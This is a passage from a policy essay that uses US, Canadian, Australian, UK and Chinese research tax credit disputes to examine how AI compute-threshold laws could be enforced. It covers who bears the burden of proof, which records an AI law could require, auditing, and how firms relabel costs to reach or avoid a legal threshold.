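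The $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York is easier to apply, because companies already total their sales for their accounts and checking that total doesn't require deciding what counts as an experiment. Some questions remain, such as whether sales through a cloud partner count before or after the partner's share, but they matter only for companies near the threshold. Leading developers are far above it. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $500 million every three days.

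Revenue is a weaker guide to companies that have raised a lot of money and sold little. In 2025 OpenAI spent $34 billion and had $13 billion of revenue, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). A developer with the same ratio would spend about $1.3 billion in the year its revenue reached $500 million, and a younger one might spend that much with almost no revenue. The younger developer could train a model above 10^26 operations and still escape the main state duties. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, it also applies late to a company whose first product sells quickly. A developer that keeps its best model for its own use might have no sales from that model.

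Lawmakers could cover companies that exceed either a revenue threshold or a research spending threshold. The largest developers would then be covered on revenue alone, and officials would have to argue about research costs only with companies that spend heavily and sell little. Those companies usually have investors who expect detailed accounts, so officials would at least have audited figures to start from.

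## Who has to prove the facts, and with what records?

Audited accounts show how much a company spent, but not what its engineers did with the money. In a research credit case the company has to prove both, and it loses if the evidence leaves the judge unsure. If an AI developer were accused of breaking a safety law, the state would usually have to prove its case while the developer held most of the evidence.

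### Why weak evidence costs a company its credit

Judges call tax credits a matter of "legislative grace" because Congress did not have to offer them. Courts therefore read them narrowly and expect the claimant to prove that it qualifies. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Gary C. George & Robin George* (2026), Judge Greaves also started from the presumption that the IRS had determined the tax correctly. Section 7491 of the tax code can shift the burden to the IRS if a taxpayer has kept proper records, cooperated and produced credible evidence, but the George family did not try to use it. Putting the burden on the claimant makes practical sense, since the company knows what its employees did and the IRS examines the claim years later.

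The burden of proof decided the Seventh Circuit's *Scott Moore v. CIR* (2024). Nevco, which makes scoreboards for sports venues, claimed the credit for the pay of its president, Gary Robert. The IRS agreed that he spent a lot of time on research. The owners said he spent roughly 50 to 65 percent of his time on new products, according to Grant Thornton's *Tax Court sides with IRS R&D credit claim*. But product development includes work that isn't qualified research, and the owners offered no estimate that separated the two, as Freeman Law's *Tax Court in Brief* (2023) explains. Nevco's payroll records couldn't be used to separate them either, because they listed hours but not tasks.

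Judge Frank Easterbrook thought the lack of written records was a big problem, but a worse one was that Robert could not say even roughly how much of his work involved experimentation. The credit for his pay was therefore zero. The appeals court treated this as a question of fact, and it overturns a trial judge's factual findings only for clear error. A company that fails to prove its hours at trial has little chance of doing so on appeal.

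Under the Cohan rule, a judge can estimate an expense that a taxpayer had but can't document. The rule is named after a 1930 case about the entertainer George M. Cohan, who had kept no receipts for his travel and entertainment costs. In research credit cases, the company must first prove that some qualified research took place, for instance that a particular employee did some of it, and then give the judge a reasonable basis for estimating the amount.

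The George family failed to do this for 2009–2011, the years before its trials. It needed figures for those years because the simplified method compares research spending with the previous three years. Its consultants, from a firm called alliantgroup, calculated that research made up 10.23 percent of feed costs in the years of the trials and applied that percentage to the earlier years. The judge rejected this estimate, partly because the consultants had greatly overstated the later research. Two specialists testified that they had tried between 2010 and 2012 to control a syndrome that stunts chickens' growth. The judge thought this work could well have been qualified research, but neither specialist gave the size of the test groups, so he counted the research for all three years as zero.

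A low base normally increases the credit, but a company with no qualified research in any one of the previous three years gets a credit of only 6 percent of its current qualified spending. This rule probably cost the family several hundred thousand dollars for 2012 and 2013. It helped for 2014, when it produced a credit of about $115,000. The usual formula would have produced none, because half the three-year average was at least $2.07 million, more than that year's $1.92 million of qualified spending. The family's credit for the three years comes to roughly $860,000, compared with the $4.5 million it had claimed.

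### Why did one client of the same adviser escape a penalty?

A company that can't prove its claim may owe a penalty as well as the tax. The penalty is usually 20 percent of the underpayment, and one ground for it is negligence, which includes failing to keep adequate records. The company can avoid the penalty by showing that it gave accurate information to a competent adviser and relied on the advice in good faith.

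Alliantgroup also prepared the claim in the U.S. Tax Court's *Mark Betz & Christine Betz* (2023), the case about air pollution systems. It charged by the hour, with its fee capped at 25 percent of the credits it found. Its client did not track employees' time, so alliantgroup interviewed three of the client's managers in April 2015. The next day it sent a spreadsheet assigning each employee a percentage of time spent on research, and a day later it sent a draft tax form showing a net credit of $501,531. The spreadsheet put 14 of 19 employees, including the vice president of sales, at 80 percent or more. At that level a separate tax rule lets a company count an employee's whole salary. Judge Nega allowed no credit and upheld penalties for three years.

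In the George case, Judge Greaves cancelled penalties of about $201,000 because the family had relied on alliantgroup's advice. The family's regular accountants had recommended the firm, which had more than 12 years' experience and spent three years on the study with open access to the company's records. The IRS cited Betz, but the judge said the court had never ruled out reliance on alliantgroup. In Suder, the only such case decided when the family sought the advice, the court had accepted that reliance.

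The better study in George explains some of the difference. But the owners in Betz had dropped their reliance argument after the trial, so the judge rejected it only in a footnote, as a fallback. The George outcome leaves the IRS with a weak deterrent. The judge allowed about $14 million of the $63 million of research expenses in the consultants' study, yet that study protected the family from a penalty. A company that pays for a long report and claims too much may risk little more than the fee and some interest.

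### How the IRS tried to get better records

The IRS would rather have evidence from the time of the research, and it has asked for it in several ways since 1998.

| Date | What the IRS asked for | When the company would write it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | The results of each experiment, in a form suited to the field | During the research | Dropped in January 2001 |
| January 2001 | The questions a project would answer and the knowledge it sought | Before the project or early in it | Removed in December 2001 |
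| December 2001 | Any records detailed enough to support the claim | No fixed time | Still the general rule |
| September 2021 | For refund claims, the projects, activities and people involved | With the claim | In use since January 2022, later relaxed |
| Tax years from 2026 | Section G of Form 6765, a breakdown by business component | With the tax return | Compulsory for most larger claims |

Companies objected to the IRS's 1998 recording step because industrial researchers often work without writing down results. In January 2001 the IRS asked instead for a short statement early in each project, which it called less burdensome. It estimated that 12,000 companies would spend an average of an hour and a half a year on this, and two and a half hours at most. Even the maximum was too low for large claimants. Union Carbide claimed 106 projects over two years, so it would have had less than three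 minutes for each.

Congress had already said in 1999 that the credit should not depend on "unreasonable record keeping requirements". Wamsley, who supported the discovery test, also supported documentation in principle but thought these rules might cost too much to administer. The IRS removed the rules that December and accepted much of the companies' case. It agreed that tracking research costs can require a business to keep records it has no other use for, and said this had made the credit burdensome for its own staff too. It also thought research varied too much to require one kind of record. A company can no longer lose its credit merely for keeping records in the wrong form.

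The flexible rule left companies unsure which records were enough. King, in *Affect of research credit final regs. on documentation*, wrote that the final regulations gave little help to companies trying to prove their claims in an audit. Phoenix Design Group lost despite having nearly 30,000 hours of time records. The George family did better without detailed logs, and Tax Controversy 360's *Pilot models at scale* interprets the case as rejecting rigid demands for proof that 80 percent of the work was experimentation.

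In 2021 a memorandum from the IRS Office of Chief Counsel set out what a company must include in a refund claim. As Tax Controversy 360 summarizes it, the company had to list every business component, the research activities on each, everyone who performed them and what each person wanted to find out. The memorandum relied on the rule that a refund claim must give the IRS enough facts to judge it, but it did not specify how much detail was enough. In 2024 the IRS stopped asking for the researchers' names and aims.

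Section G extends the same approach to ordinary returns. Hehle (2026), in *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, warns that most accounting firms still work from spreadsheets and interviews, a method not designed for this kind of reporting. Alliantgroup used the same method to prepare the Betz claim. The IRS's instructions partly address the cost objection by exempting many smaller claimants and limiting the list to 50 components. A company still fills in Section G after the year ends, so the form does not guarantee that anyone took notes during the work. But the company has to divide its costs by project within months, while its employees can still remember the work. The George company filed its claims about one to four years after the research.

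The cost of proving expenses still affects which ones companies claim. The George company claimed only feed and other supplies for its trials. The judge attributed this to the cost of proving wages compared with the credit they would have earned.

### Who carries the burden under an AI law?

In a research tax credit dispute, the taxpayer is claiming the money and also has the records, which are two good reasons to make it prove its case. Under an AI law, those reasons would apply to different parties. An attorney general who sued for a penalty in California or New York would normally have to prove that the model was above the threshold and that the developer had broken a duty, but the developer would have the compute logs and test results.

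The invented developer described earlier has a total of 8×10^25 operations without its abandoned runs and the synthetic data. If nobody can tell from its logs whether the released model started from a checkpoint of an abandoned run, the gap would count against the developer in tax court, as vague time records counted against Phoenix. In a state court, it would probably count against the attorney general. If so, a developer near the threshold has a reason to keep fewer records, the opposite of a taxpayer's incentive. This is an inference, as no court appears to have decided such a case.

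Tax penalties are a closer comparison than the credit, because the IRS has to produce evidence first in penalty cases. In Betz, it showed that the company had not kept adequate records, which was evidence of negligence because the regulations required them. This suggests that if an AI law expressly required developers to log their training compute, a state could prove a violation by showing that the log was missing, without reconstructing the total.

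The EU puts some of the burden of proof on developers by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The AI Act also requires developers to document their training compute, and the European Commission can fine them for incorrect or incomplete answers to its requests. But if a developer reports a total below the threshold, the Commission still has to show that the figure is wrong.

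### Can anyone check a reported total?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. It assessed 20 mechanisms in or around the hardware that might help verify them.

The easiest check uses records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as the number of chips a customer rented and for how long. A bill for 14,000 H100 chips over 100 days would show that they could have performed at most about 1.2×10^26 operations. If the developer reported 6×10^25 operations because the chips ran at half their peak speed, the bill would not show whether that was true. Billing records can therefore expose a large understatement but can't settle a dispute near the threshold. They also don't cover developers that own their data centers, and no single cloud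 company has records of the whole run if a developer splits it among several.

Officials looking for undeclared training could use software that recognizes it from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that were right 95 percent of the time across ten model designs. If one job in a hundred were AI training and the software were wrong equally often about both kinds of job, about five of every six alarms would be false. No one has systematically tested such software against a developer that disguises its work.

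Meters inside the chips would give better figures. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need between 18 months and four years to develop meters suitable for regulation, and another four years to deploy them widely. Even a perfect meter would not show whether a run contributed to the released model, so officials would still need the developer's records or testimony from people who were involved.

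### Reports, fines and whistleblowers

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes in advance | Published safety framework | Published safety framework | Technical documentation, including training compute |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
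| Protection for employees who report | Special rules for safety staff | Probably the state's general law | General EU rules |

A published framework is the nearest AI equivalent of the January 2001 record rule, because in it the developer states what it will test and how it will respond to the results before anyone knows them. A state can hold the developer to the framework only with evidence of what the developer did afterward, which the framework can't provide.

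Incident reports can supply some of that evidence. A report written within days would have settled the date of the vaccine trial for which the George company lost its credit. If developers object that a report written within 72 hours will contain mistakes, officials could let them correct it later and keep both versions, since the first shows what they knew at the time.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. If one of them shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, for instance, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. If Moore is a guide, employees will probably be better at revealing that something happened than at measuring it. An engineer could tell the attorney general that the developer had left a run out of its total, but officials would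 need the log to find out its size.

The American fines are small for the companies they cover. Anthropic, for example, earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A large developer that preferred to hide its compute total might accept the fine, although bad publicity and repeated violations would cost it more. By contrast, a company that can't support its research credit loses the credit, so its loss grows with the size of the claim.

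### Which records should an AI law require?

The tax disputes suggest asking developers for a few records that they make as they work and mostly need anyway. One could be a log of large training runs that gives each run's dates, chips and hours, estimated operations, and starting checkpoint, and notes whether any later model used the results. Without a log, officials trying to decide which runs belong to which model would have the same trouble that Little Sandy Coal had in dividing its engineers' pay among ships.

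A minimum run size would limit the record-keeping. If the law required separate entries only for runs of at least 10^24 operations, a total of 10^26 operations could include at most 100 such runs, and the developer could record its smaller runs as a monthly total. If each entry took an hour, 100 entries would take one employee two and a half weeks.

Developers should also keep a record of each capability test, listing the model version, the tools it had, the number of attempts and the results. Under a capability trigger, officials would need these records to judge how hard the developer had tried to bring out the model's capabilities. Protecting the records would cost more than writing them, because a detailed file on how a model helped with a weapon would be dangerous if stolen. Officials could read the most sensitive ones on the developer's premises.

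An AI law also needs a consequence for a missing log. It could follow the January 2001 regulations, which gave a presumption to companies with early paperwork. The law could presume that a properly logged total is correct and make a developer without a log prove that it stayed below the threshold. A court should be able to excuse a developer that lost its logs by accident, as Trinity lost many of its records to Hurricane Katrina. The duty to keep logs would also have to start well below the threshold, perhaps at a tenth of it, or a developer could avoid logging by claiming to be under the threshold.

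A developer might still write its log with a regulator in mind. The data its software produces when scheduling a run would be harder to suspect, like the George company's feed recipes. Regulators should accept that data in whatever form the developer keeps it, as the IRS has done for research records since 2001. They should also have a few developers time the work before publishing an estimate of how long it takes, so that they don't repeat the IRS's estimate of an hour and a half.

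## Who makes the technical judgement for the agency?

Good logs only help an agency that employs people who can interpret them. The IRS agents who audit companies are mostly trained in accounting. For research credit claims, the IRS adds engineers and a small group of specialists in the credit, called technical advisers. They need to understand the science well enough to tell an experiment from routine work, though judging its quality isn't their job.

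### What an IRS examiner asks for

Examiners work from the IRS's *Audit techniques guide* (2005), which the technical advisers wrote as suggestions, not as an official statement of the law. The examiner first asks for a list of every project in the claim, a full description of each, and the business component it belonged to. The examiner then interviews employees to check the records.

Much of the guide turns technical questions into searches for documents. Research earns no credit after commercial production begins, for example, so the IRS suggests looking for the form on which managers approved the product for release. To find out whether a client funded the work, the examiner asks for complete contracts, including later changes. A tax agent can do this without an engineering degree. Deciding whether a series of tests really compared alternatives is harder, and the agent needs an engineer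 or some background in the industry. The IRS's *Pharmaceutical Industry Research Credit Audit Guidelines* (2004) therefore give agents an overview of how companies develop drugs.

Refund claims caused more trouble. Advisers often delivered them as ready-made studies in several binders, and some examiners seem to have checked the adviser's method without examining the research. The IRS's *Research Credit Claims Audit Techniques Guide (RCCATG)* (2008) told examiners to send every such claimant a standard questionnaire and to consult a technical adviser about the answers. The company, not the examiner, had to find the relevant pages in the binders. If the support was too weak, the examiner could refuse the claim without a full audit.

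The guide's model case was Eustace, about a software company called Applied Systems. Its tax manager had listed the salaries of the 227 employees, out of 450, who he thought qualified, and six employees testified about their work. The Tax Court called the reconstruction "unreliable, inaccurate, incomplete, and wholly insufficient". Refusing a claim for reasons like these takes much less technical knowledge than judging the software, so an agency short of engineers has a reason to dispute a claimant's records.

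### A few projects stand in for the rest

Examining hundreds of projects is too expensive for either side, so they often agree on a few and apply the result to the others. In the Phoenix case, for example, three projects represented more than 200. A small sample lets engineers and judges study each project properly, but a lot of money depends on which projects are chosen.

Suppose a company claims the credit for 11 projects, six of which qualify, and the two sides pick two at random to settle the whole claim. Neither project will qualify about 18 percent of the time, and both will qualify about 27 percent of the time. So in nearly half of all draws, a company that deserves slightly more than half its claim gets everything or nothing. In practice, the two sides usually negotiate the sample, and each has a reason to push for the projects that suit it.

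Companies with thousands of projects use larger random samples, for which the IRS has published rules. According to Roberson and colleagues, examiners often challenge these samples anyway. The instructions for the new Form 6765 made matters worse by requiring companies that sample to report on every business component, including those they never looked at. In March 2026 a senior IRS adviser, David Hudson, said he did not think this was the right approach and that the agency would change the form.

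Many disputes end in a settlement. IRS officials told the Government Accountability Office that companies that increased their claims late in an audit often settled for "50 cents on the dollar" as soon as the IRS objected (*Tax Policy*, 2009). A company that expects to settle for half its claim has a reason to claim more.

The KPMG advisers report that audit teams now push fast-track settlement, in which an Appeals officer mediates while the audit is still open. A company can also negotiate a prefiling agreement before it files. The agreement can cover the current year and up to four more, which suits companies that make similar claims every year.

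### Using an audited number instead

In September 2017 the IRS offered large companies a way to avoid most of the technical argument. American accounting standards require companies to disclose their research and development costs under ASC 730. The IRS's *Guidance for allowance of the Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2017) allowed a company to adjust the disclosed figure by a fixed formula and use the result as its qualified expenses. This is a safe harbor, meaning that examiners "will not challenge" the number if the company has followed the formula.

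The company needed at least $10 million in assets and financial statements audited by an independent accountant, with research costs shown separately. An executive had to sign the calculation under penalty of perjury. An invented company might calculate its figure like this:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Research and development cost in the audited accounts | $500 million |
| Subtract foreign subsidiaries | –$100 million |
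| Subtract depreciation, rent and overhead | –$70 million |
| Subtract payments to outside researchers | –$50 million |
| Subtract employees' pay as the accounts record it | –$220 million |
| Add 95 percent of researchers' taxable pay ($180 million) | +$171 million |
| Add 95 percent of first-level supervisors' taxable pay ($20 million) | +$19 million |
| Add higher managers' pay, up to a tenth of the two lines above | +$19 million |
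| Amount the IRS accepts | $269 million |

The company could still claim more, for instance for outside researchers, but the IRS might audit the extra in the usual way.

The IRS's *FAQs* on the directive state that the agency does not determine whether the research qualifies. An engineer in a research department counts at 95 percent whether she spent the year experimenting or copying drawings. The formula sacrifices accuracy for certainty, which the IRS justified by citing the burden of a full examination on companies and its own staff.

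The agency also said it trusted the accountants because oversight bodies inspect auditing firms and most accountants would not risk their licenses to falsify a research figure. These are good reasons not to expect fraud, but weaker reasons not to expect generous labelling. If a company moves $10 million of ordinary engineering into its research line, its profit stays the same, so its shareholders have little reason to object. Still, the company prepares the figure for investors, and the figure exists whether or not anyone claims a credit, as the George company's feed recipes did.

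The formula works poorly for software because accounting rules treat most programs that customers use online as internal-use software, whose development costs generally fall outside ASC 730. The old argument about a bank's software therefore came up again under the accounting standards. An AI developer that offers its models online could have the same problem, depending on how it accounts for training.

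The arrangement also became more demanding. The IRS's *Guidance for Allowance of the Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2020) required companies to keep twelve kinds of documents, including an explanation of their method and evidence of their internal controls. If the audit team was not satisfied, a manager could decide that the directive did not apply. The IRS website now labels that version historical. It is hard to tell whether the directive reduced disputes, because companies chose whether to use it and those with the least doubtful claims may have been the most eager to do so.

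### What the government's own auditors found

GAO compared the research credits that about 105 large corporations claimed each year from 2000 to 2004 with the IRS's latest position on those claims. The companies claimed about $15.5 billion in total, and the IRS would have allowed about $3 billion less, or 19 percent. The gap was widest for 2002, at 27 percent. The companies probably won some of the money back in Appeals or in court, so the figures are a better measure of disagreement than of error.

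Tax advisers told GAO that examiners demanded more innovation than the law required. They also said the IRS rejected claims for managers' pay because of their job titles, although companies with few layers of management often give their best researchers senior titles to pay them more. IRS officials denied applying a higher standard and said managers' pay could count if the company proved how the managers spent their time. But one official agreed that examiners needed a clearer explanation of "information available to the taxpayer", the phrase on which much of the Union Carbide case depended.

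GAO recommended more guidance and a working group of officials and taxpayers to agree on acceptable records. It thought the two sides' needs conflicted, because letting companies' experts estimate research time afterward would be cheaper, but the experts would have a reason to exaggerate and the IRS could not check their estimates. The Treasury promised further guidance within months, but its final rules on internal-use software took another seven years.

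Small firms can set the credit against payroll taxes if their gross receipts are below $5 million, a test that requires no scientific judgement. *Controls for the Qualified Small Business Payroll Tax Credit Were Updated* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined 7,297 returns and found that the IRS had allowed 40 firms above the limit to claim $3.1 million.

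That is only about one return in 180, but comparing receipts with $5 million doesn't require an engineer. TIGTA had also reported the weakness in December 2018, when it identified 81 firms that appeared to be ineligible. A compute threshold could fail in the same way if nobody checks the totals that developers report.

Choosing which companies to audit is also difficult. In fiscal years 2016 to 2018, 47.2 percent of IRS audits of large companies ended with no extra tax due, according to Accounting Today's *IRS wasting millions on audits with no results, watchdog says*. Those audits took about as much time as the ones that led to extra tax. The figure covers all tax issues, so it does not show how often the IRS was wrong about research.

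### Fewer engineers for the same claims

The IRS lost much of its expertise in 2025. The government cut the agency's workforce from 102,000 to under 76,000 in the first half of the year, CFO Dive reported. The division that audits large companies shrank from 6,763 employees to 5,023, and Appeals from 1,775 to 1,263, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *After ‘Smooth’ 2025 Tax Season, Taxpayer Advocate Anticipates Challenges This Year*.

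The engineers fared worse than that, as Roberson and colleagues cite a ProPublica report from March 2025 that the large-business division had eliminated 120 of its roughly 260 engineering jobs. If the remaining engineers, about 140, had reviewed every corporate claim for 2021, each would have had more than 200 on top of their other work. The IRS had also sent questions about internal-use software to MITRE, a non-profit research organization, under contracts that it canceled in spring 2025.

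The KPMG advisers have not seen a meaningful fall in the number of audits, but they see more junior engineers leading them, often with little experience of the company's industry. They advise clients to expect to spend time teaching these engineers. They also expect the IRS to use pattern-detection software to select claims, such as those where the credit jumps but headcount does not. Examiners seem to be using AI tools to draft requests for information, so companies may receive more detailed questions from people who are less able to judge the answers.

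### Canada, Australia and the UK

Canada offers a similar incentive, but its tax agency answers the technical question itself. The Canada Revenue Agency employs scientists and engineers as research and technology advisers, who decide whether the work qualifies, while financial reviewers check the costs.

This puts expertise close to the decision, but it caused a problem in HLP Solution, a 2015 case in the Tax Court of Canada. The government wanted to call one of its advisers as an expert witness. The judge refused because the adviser had already reviewed the company's claim for the agency and so was not independent enough.

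Australia splits the work between two agencies. A company registers its research with an industry body, now called Industry Innovation and Science Australia, and claims the money from the tax office. If the industry body finds that an activity does not qualify, the tax office has to accept the finding.

In 2019 the Full Federal Court heard a dispute about Moreton Resources, which had run a pilot project in Queensland to turn coal into gas underground. The industry body had rejected the work and a tribunal had agreed. The court found that the tribunal had misread the legal definition, partly by taking too narrow a view of experiments that try a known technology at a new site, and sent the case back. A body separate from the tax office had made the technical judgement, but it still had to interpret the law to do so.

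In the UK, the test depends on what a "competent professional" in the field would have known. Government guidelines require a project to seek an advance in the field's overall knowledge or capability, not just the company's own, and to face an uncertainty that such a professional could not readily resolve. This is close to the discovery test that the US Treasury abandoned in 2001. The British version has lasted for more than twenty years, perhaps because a company can rely on a qualified person's opinion instead of proving what every rival knew.

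The tax authority, HMRC, can lose a case if it has no expert of its own. In a 2024 case, the company Get Onbord had used AI to automate the identity checks that financial firms make on customers. HMRC argued that the work only combined existing tools. The tribunal accepted the evidence of the company's specialist, noted that HMRC had offered no expert evidence against it, and allowed the claim. HMRC's high estimates of error and fraud in these reliefs suggest that the test has not stopped bad claims, though the estimates don't show how much of the problem is due to the test and how much to poor checking.

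### Did better expertise reduce disputes?

The evidence is too limited for a firm answer. The three foreign cases illustrate how each design can go wrong, but not how often it does. The countries also differ in their definitions, the size of their incentives and the cost of going to court, so a simple count of lawsuits would not be a fair comparison. The US cuts might serve as a test, since the IRS lost engineers while the law on qualified research stayed much the same. But audits take years, and the new Form 6765 arrived at about the same time, which would make the effect of the cuts harder to isolate.

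Norwest and Moreton both depended on where the law sets the threshold, which suggests that experts cannot settle that question. Technical staff probably help most early on, when they can drop weak objections and identify the few facts that matter. Canada's experience suggests using someone else as the witness if the case reaches court.

### Who would decide about an AI model?

The bodies that might judge AI models differ more in their powers than the tax agencies do.

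| Body | People | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials | Can demand documents and access to models; the Commission can fine developers |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | Can alert the AI Office to a risky model and help to evaluate models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government technical staff in the Commerce Department | Tests models by agreement with developers; cannot fine them |
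| California | Lawyers in the attorney general's office; emergency officials receive incident reports | Can sue for penalties; SB 53 gives no right to test a model |
| New York | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Registers developers and can write regulations; the attorney general sues |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Private firms | Must audit each large developer every year |

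The AI Office has a small staff for a regulator, but it also has few models to supervise. In 2025 it had roughly four employees for each of the about 30 models above 10^25 operations counted earlier, though many of those employees work on other parts of the Act. Before the cuts, the IRS's large-business division had twice as many engineers as the AI Office had staff, to cover thousands of claims a year. The Office can also appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, as the IRS once used MITRE.

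Like Australia's industry body, the scientific panel separates technical advice from enforcement, but its alerts do not bind the Commission. If the Commission relied on a panel member's evaluation and then on the same person's evidence in court, HLP Solution suggests that the developer would challenge that person's independence. This is an inference from a Canadian tax case, and EU judges may see it differently.

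The American Center is the former AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed in June 2025. It has the kind of technical staff that state officials lack, but not the states' legal powers. An attorney general would probably have to hire experts for each case. Without them, the state could lose as HMRC did in Get Onbord, where HMRC failed because it had no expert, even though the company had the burden of proof. In a suit for a penalty, the state would normally have that burden, so evidence from the developer's engineers could do even more damage if the state had no expert.

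### What could Illinois's auditors check?

Illinois will rely on private auditors, as the IRS did when it accepted audited research figures. However, financial auditors check accounts against a long-published standard, and a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies. AI auditing does not yet have an equivalent standard or board.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, and rules on independence, such as a waiting period for people who move between AI developers and auditing firms. They also want to find ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of them work at organizations that evaluate AI models, so they would benefit from more demand for audits. But their worry about payment has a parallel in tax, since the consultants' fee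 in Betz could rise with the credits they found.

They describe four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the developer tells them. The second gives auditors more access to confidential information. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Unless methods improve a lot before 2028, an Illinois audit will therefore be better at catching carelessness than deliberate deception.

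An annual audit can also go out of date before the next one. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its models and software. They suggest that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. This mattered less for the ASC 730 directive, because a company's research spending for a past year does not change after the auditor signs the accounts.

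IRS examiners faced with binders of research studies sometimes checked an adviser's method and never reached the research. State officials who receive a long audit report and have few technical staff could easily do the same, though this too is an inference from tax. They could guard against it by picking a few of the auditor's findings at random each year and paying a different firm to repeat the tests.

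## How do firms respond to a legal line?

Many companies change their business or their paperwork in response to a legal threshold, well before any audit. How they change depends on whether they want the law to cover them. A company gets a tax credit when the IRS accepts its work as qualified research, so it has a reason to describe as much work as possible that way. A company that would take on new duties at 50 employees has a reason to employ 49, or to report 49. An AI developer near a compute threshold usually has a reason to avoid coverage too.

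### Old costs under a new name

Relabelling means classifying an existing cost as research, which raises a company's reported research without increasing its actual research. The loose definition of research in the 1981 credit made this easy.

Totals alone can't show how much relabelling took place. When reported research rises after a new tax break, some of the increase may be new work, and some may be research that companies had never counted separately. The GAO's early interviews can't show this either, because the 30 companies that said the credit had made no difference may have described their research accurately and collected money for work they would have done anyway.

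Economists noticed the relabelling problem almost at once. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) cite discussions of it by Eisner, Albert and Sullivan in 1984 and by Mansfield and Switzer in 1985. Chen and Liu's team could measure relabelling more directly because they had Chinese companies' tax records and were studying a tax break with a sharp threshold.

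### Just above the line in China

China taxes most corporate profits at 25 percent but charges certified high-tech companies 15 percent. To qualify, a company has to spend a minimum share of its sales on research. Under a 2008 reform, the minimum was 6 percent for companies with sales under 50 million renminbi (about $8 million), 4 percent for those up to 200 million, and 3 percent for larger ones.

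The tax cut applies to all of a company's profit, so a little more research can save a lot of tax. Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion renminbi, profits of 100 million and research costs of 29 million, or 2.9 percent of sales. If it reports another 1 million in research costs, its tax bill falls by about 10 million.

Chen and colleagues studied about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Large companies clustered just above 3 percent, medium-sized ones just above 4 percent and small ones just above 6 percent, and no group clustered at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned companies, which already paid low tax rates before 2008, did not cluster until the government ended their special treatment. These patterns leave little doubt that the tax break caused the clustering.

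The researchers then used the companies' accounts to look for relabelling. Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with office salaries and business travel. At each threshold, reported research jumped and other administrative expenses dropped. For large companies the drop was about 0.8 percent of sales, roughly a quarter of the research they needed to qualify. This pattern suggests relabelling. Some companies may really have cut office costs to pay for research, or started to count their research properly, but it is unlikely that so many did so at exactly the level that earned a tax cut.

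Chen and colleagues modelled companies' choices and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of the research that participating companies reported. The share ranged from about 4 percent to 42 percent. Companies with poor opportunities for research relabelled more.

They also estimated that actual research rose by 16.4 percent at the median participating company. Together, the two estimates suggest that a company that would have spent 100 on research spent about 116 and reported about 154. Relabelling would then make up about two thirds of the reported increase, though this calculation is rough because it mixes a median with an average. The working paper that preceded the article, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), put the share at 30 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

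Companies could also have reached the threshold by reporting lower sales, but the researchers found no sign of this. Chinese tax officials can check sales against the invoices of a company's customers. The change appeared instead in reported research spending, where it is much harder for an outsider to check whether a particular salary belongs.

### How much of the extra research is real?

Relabelling clearly doesn't explain the whole effect. Chen and colleagues found that actual research also increased, and that doubling it raises a company's productivity by about 9 percent, which renamed office costs would not do. They also cite several studies of sudden changes in other countries' tax breaks, including Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), who compared British companies just above and below a size limit for more generous relief. Those that became eligible reported more research and also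 obtained more patents, which they could not get by relabelling costs.

In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a larger tax cut produced more actual research, but it also raised the share of reported research that was relabelled. They found that a sharp threshold could be better value than an ordinary credit where relabelling is easy, because fewer companies qualify and officials can check each one more thoroughly.

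### Why did error and fraud fall in Britain?

The British tax authority, HMRC, used to think that about 5.5 percent of the money it gave small and medium-sized companies for research was lost to error and fraud. When it examined a random sample of claims from 2020–21, it found a rate of 24.4 percent, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023), and the estimated loss across all companies rose from £338 million to £1.13 billion. *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026) notes that about half of all claims broke the rules in some way, and mentions a claim for footballers' wages.

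The rate has fallen since then. The figures in the table come from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) for 2021–22 and from HMRC (2026) for the later years.

| Year | Estimated loss | Share of all research relief | Share of relief in the small-company scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | £1.34 billion | 17.6% | – |
| 2022–23 | £759 million | 9.9% | 14.7% |
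| 2023–24 | £493 million | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| 2024–25 (projection) | £442 million | 5.3% | 11.0% |
| 2025–26 (projection) | £475 million | 5.3% | 11.0% |

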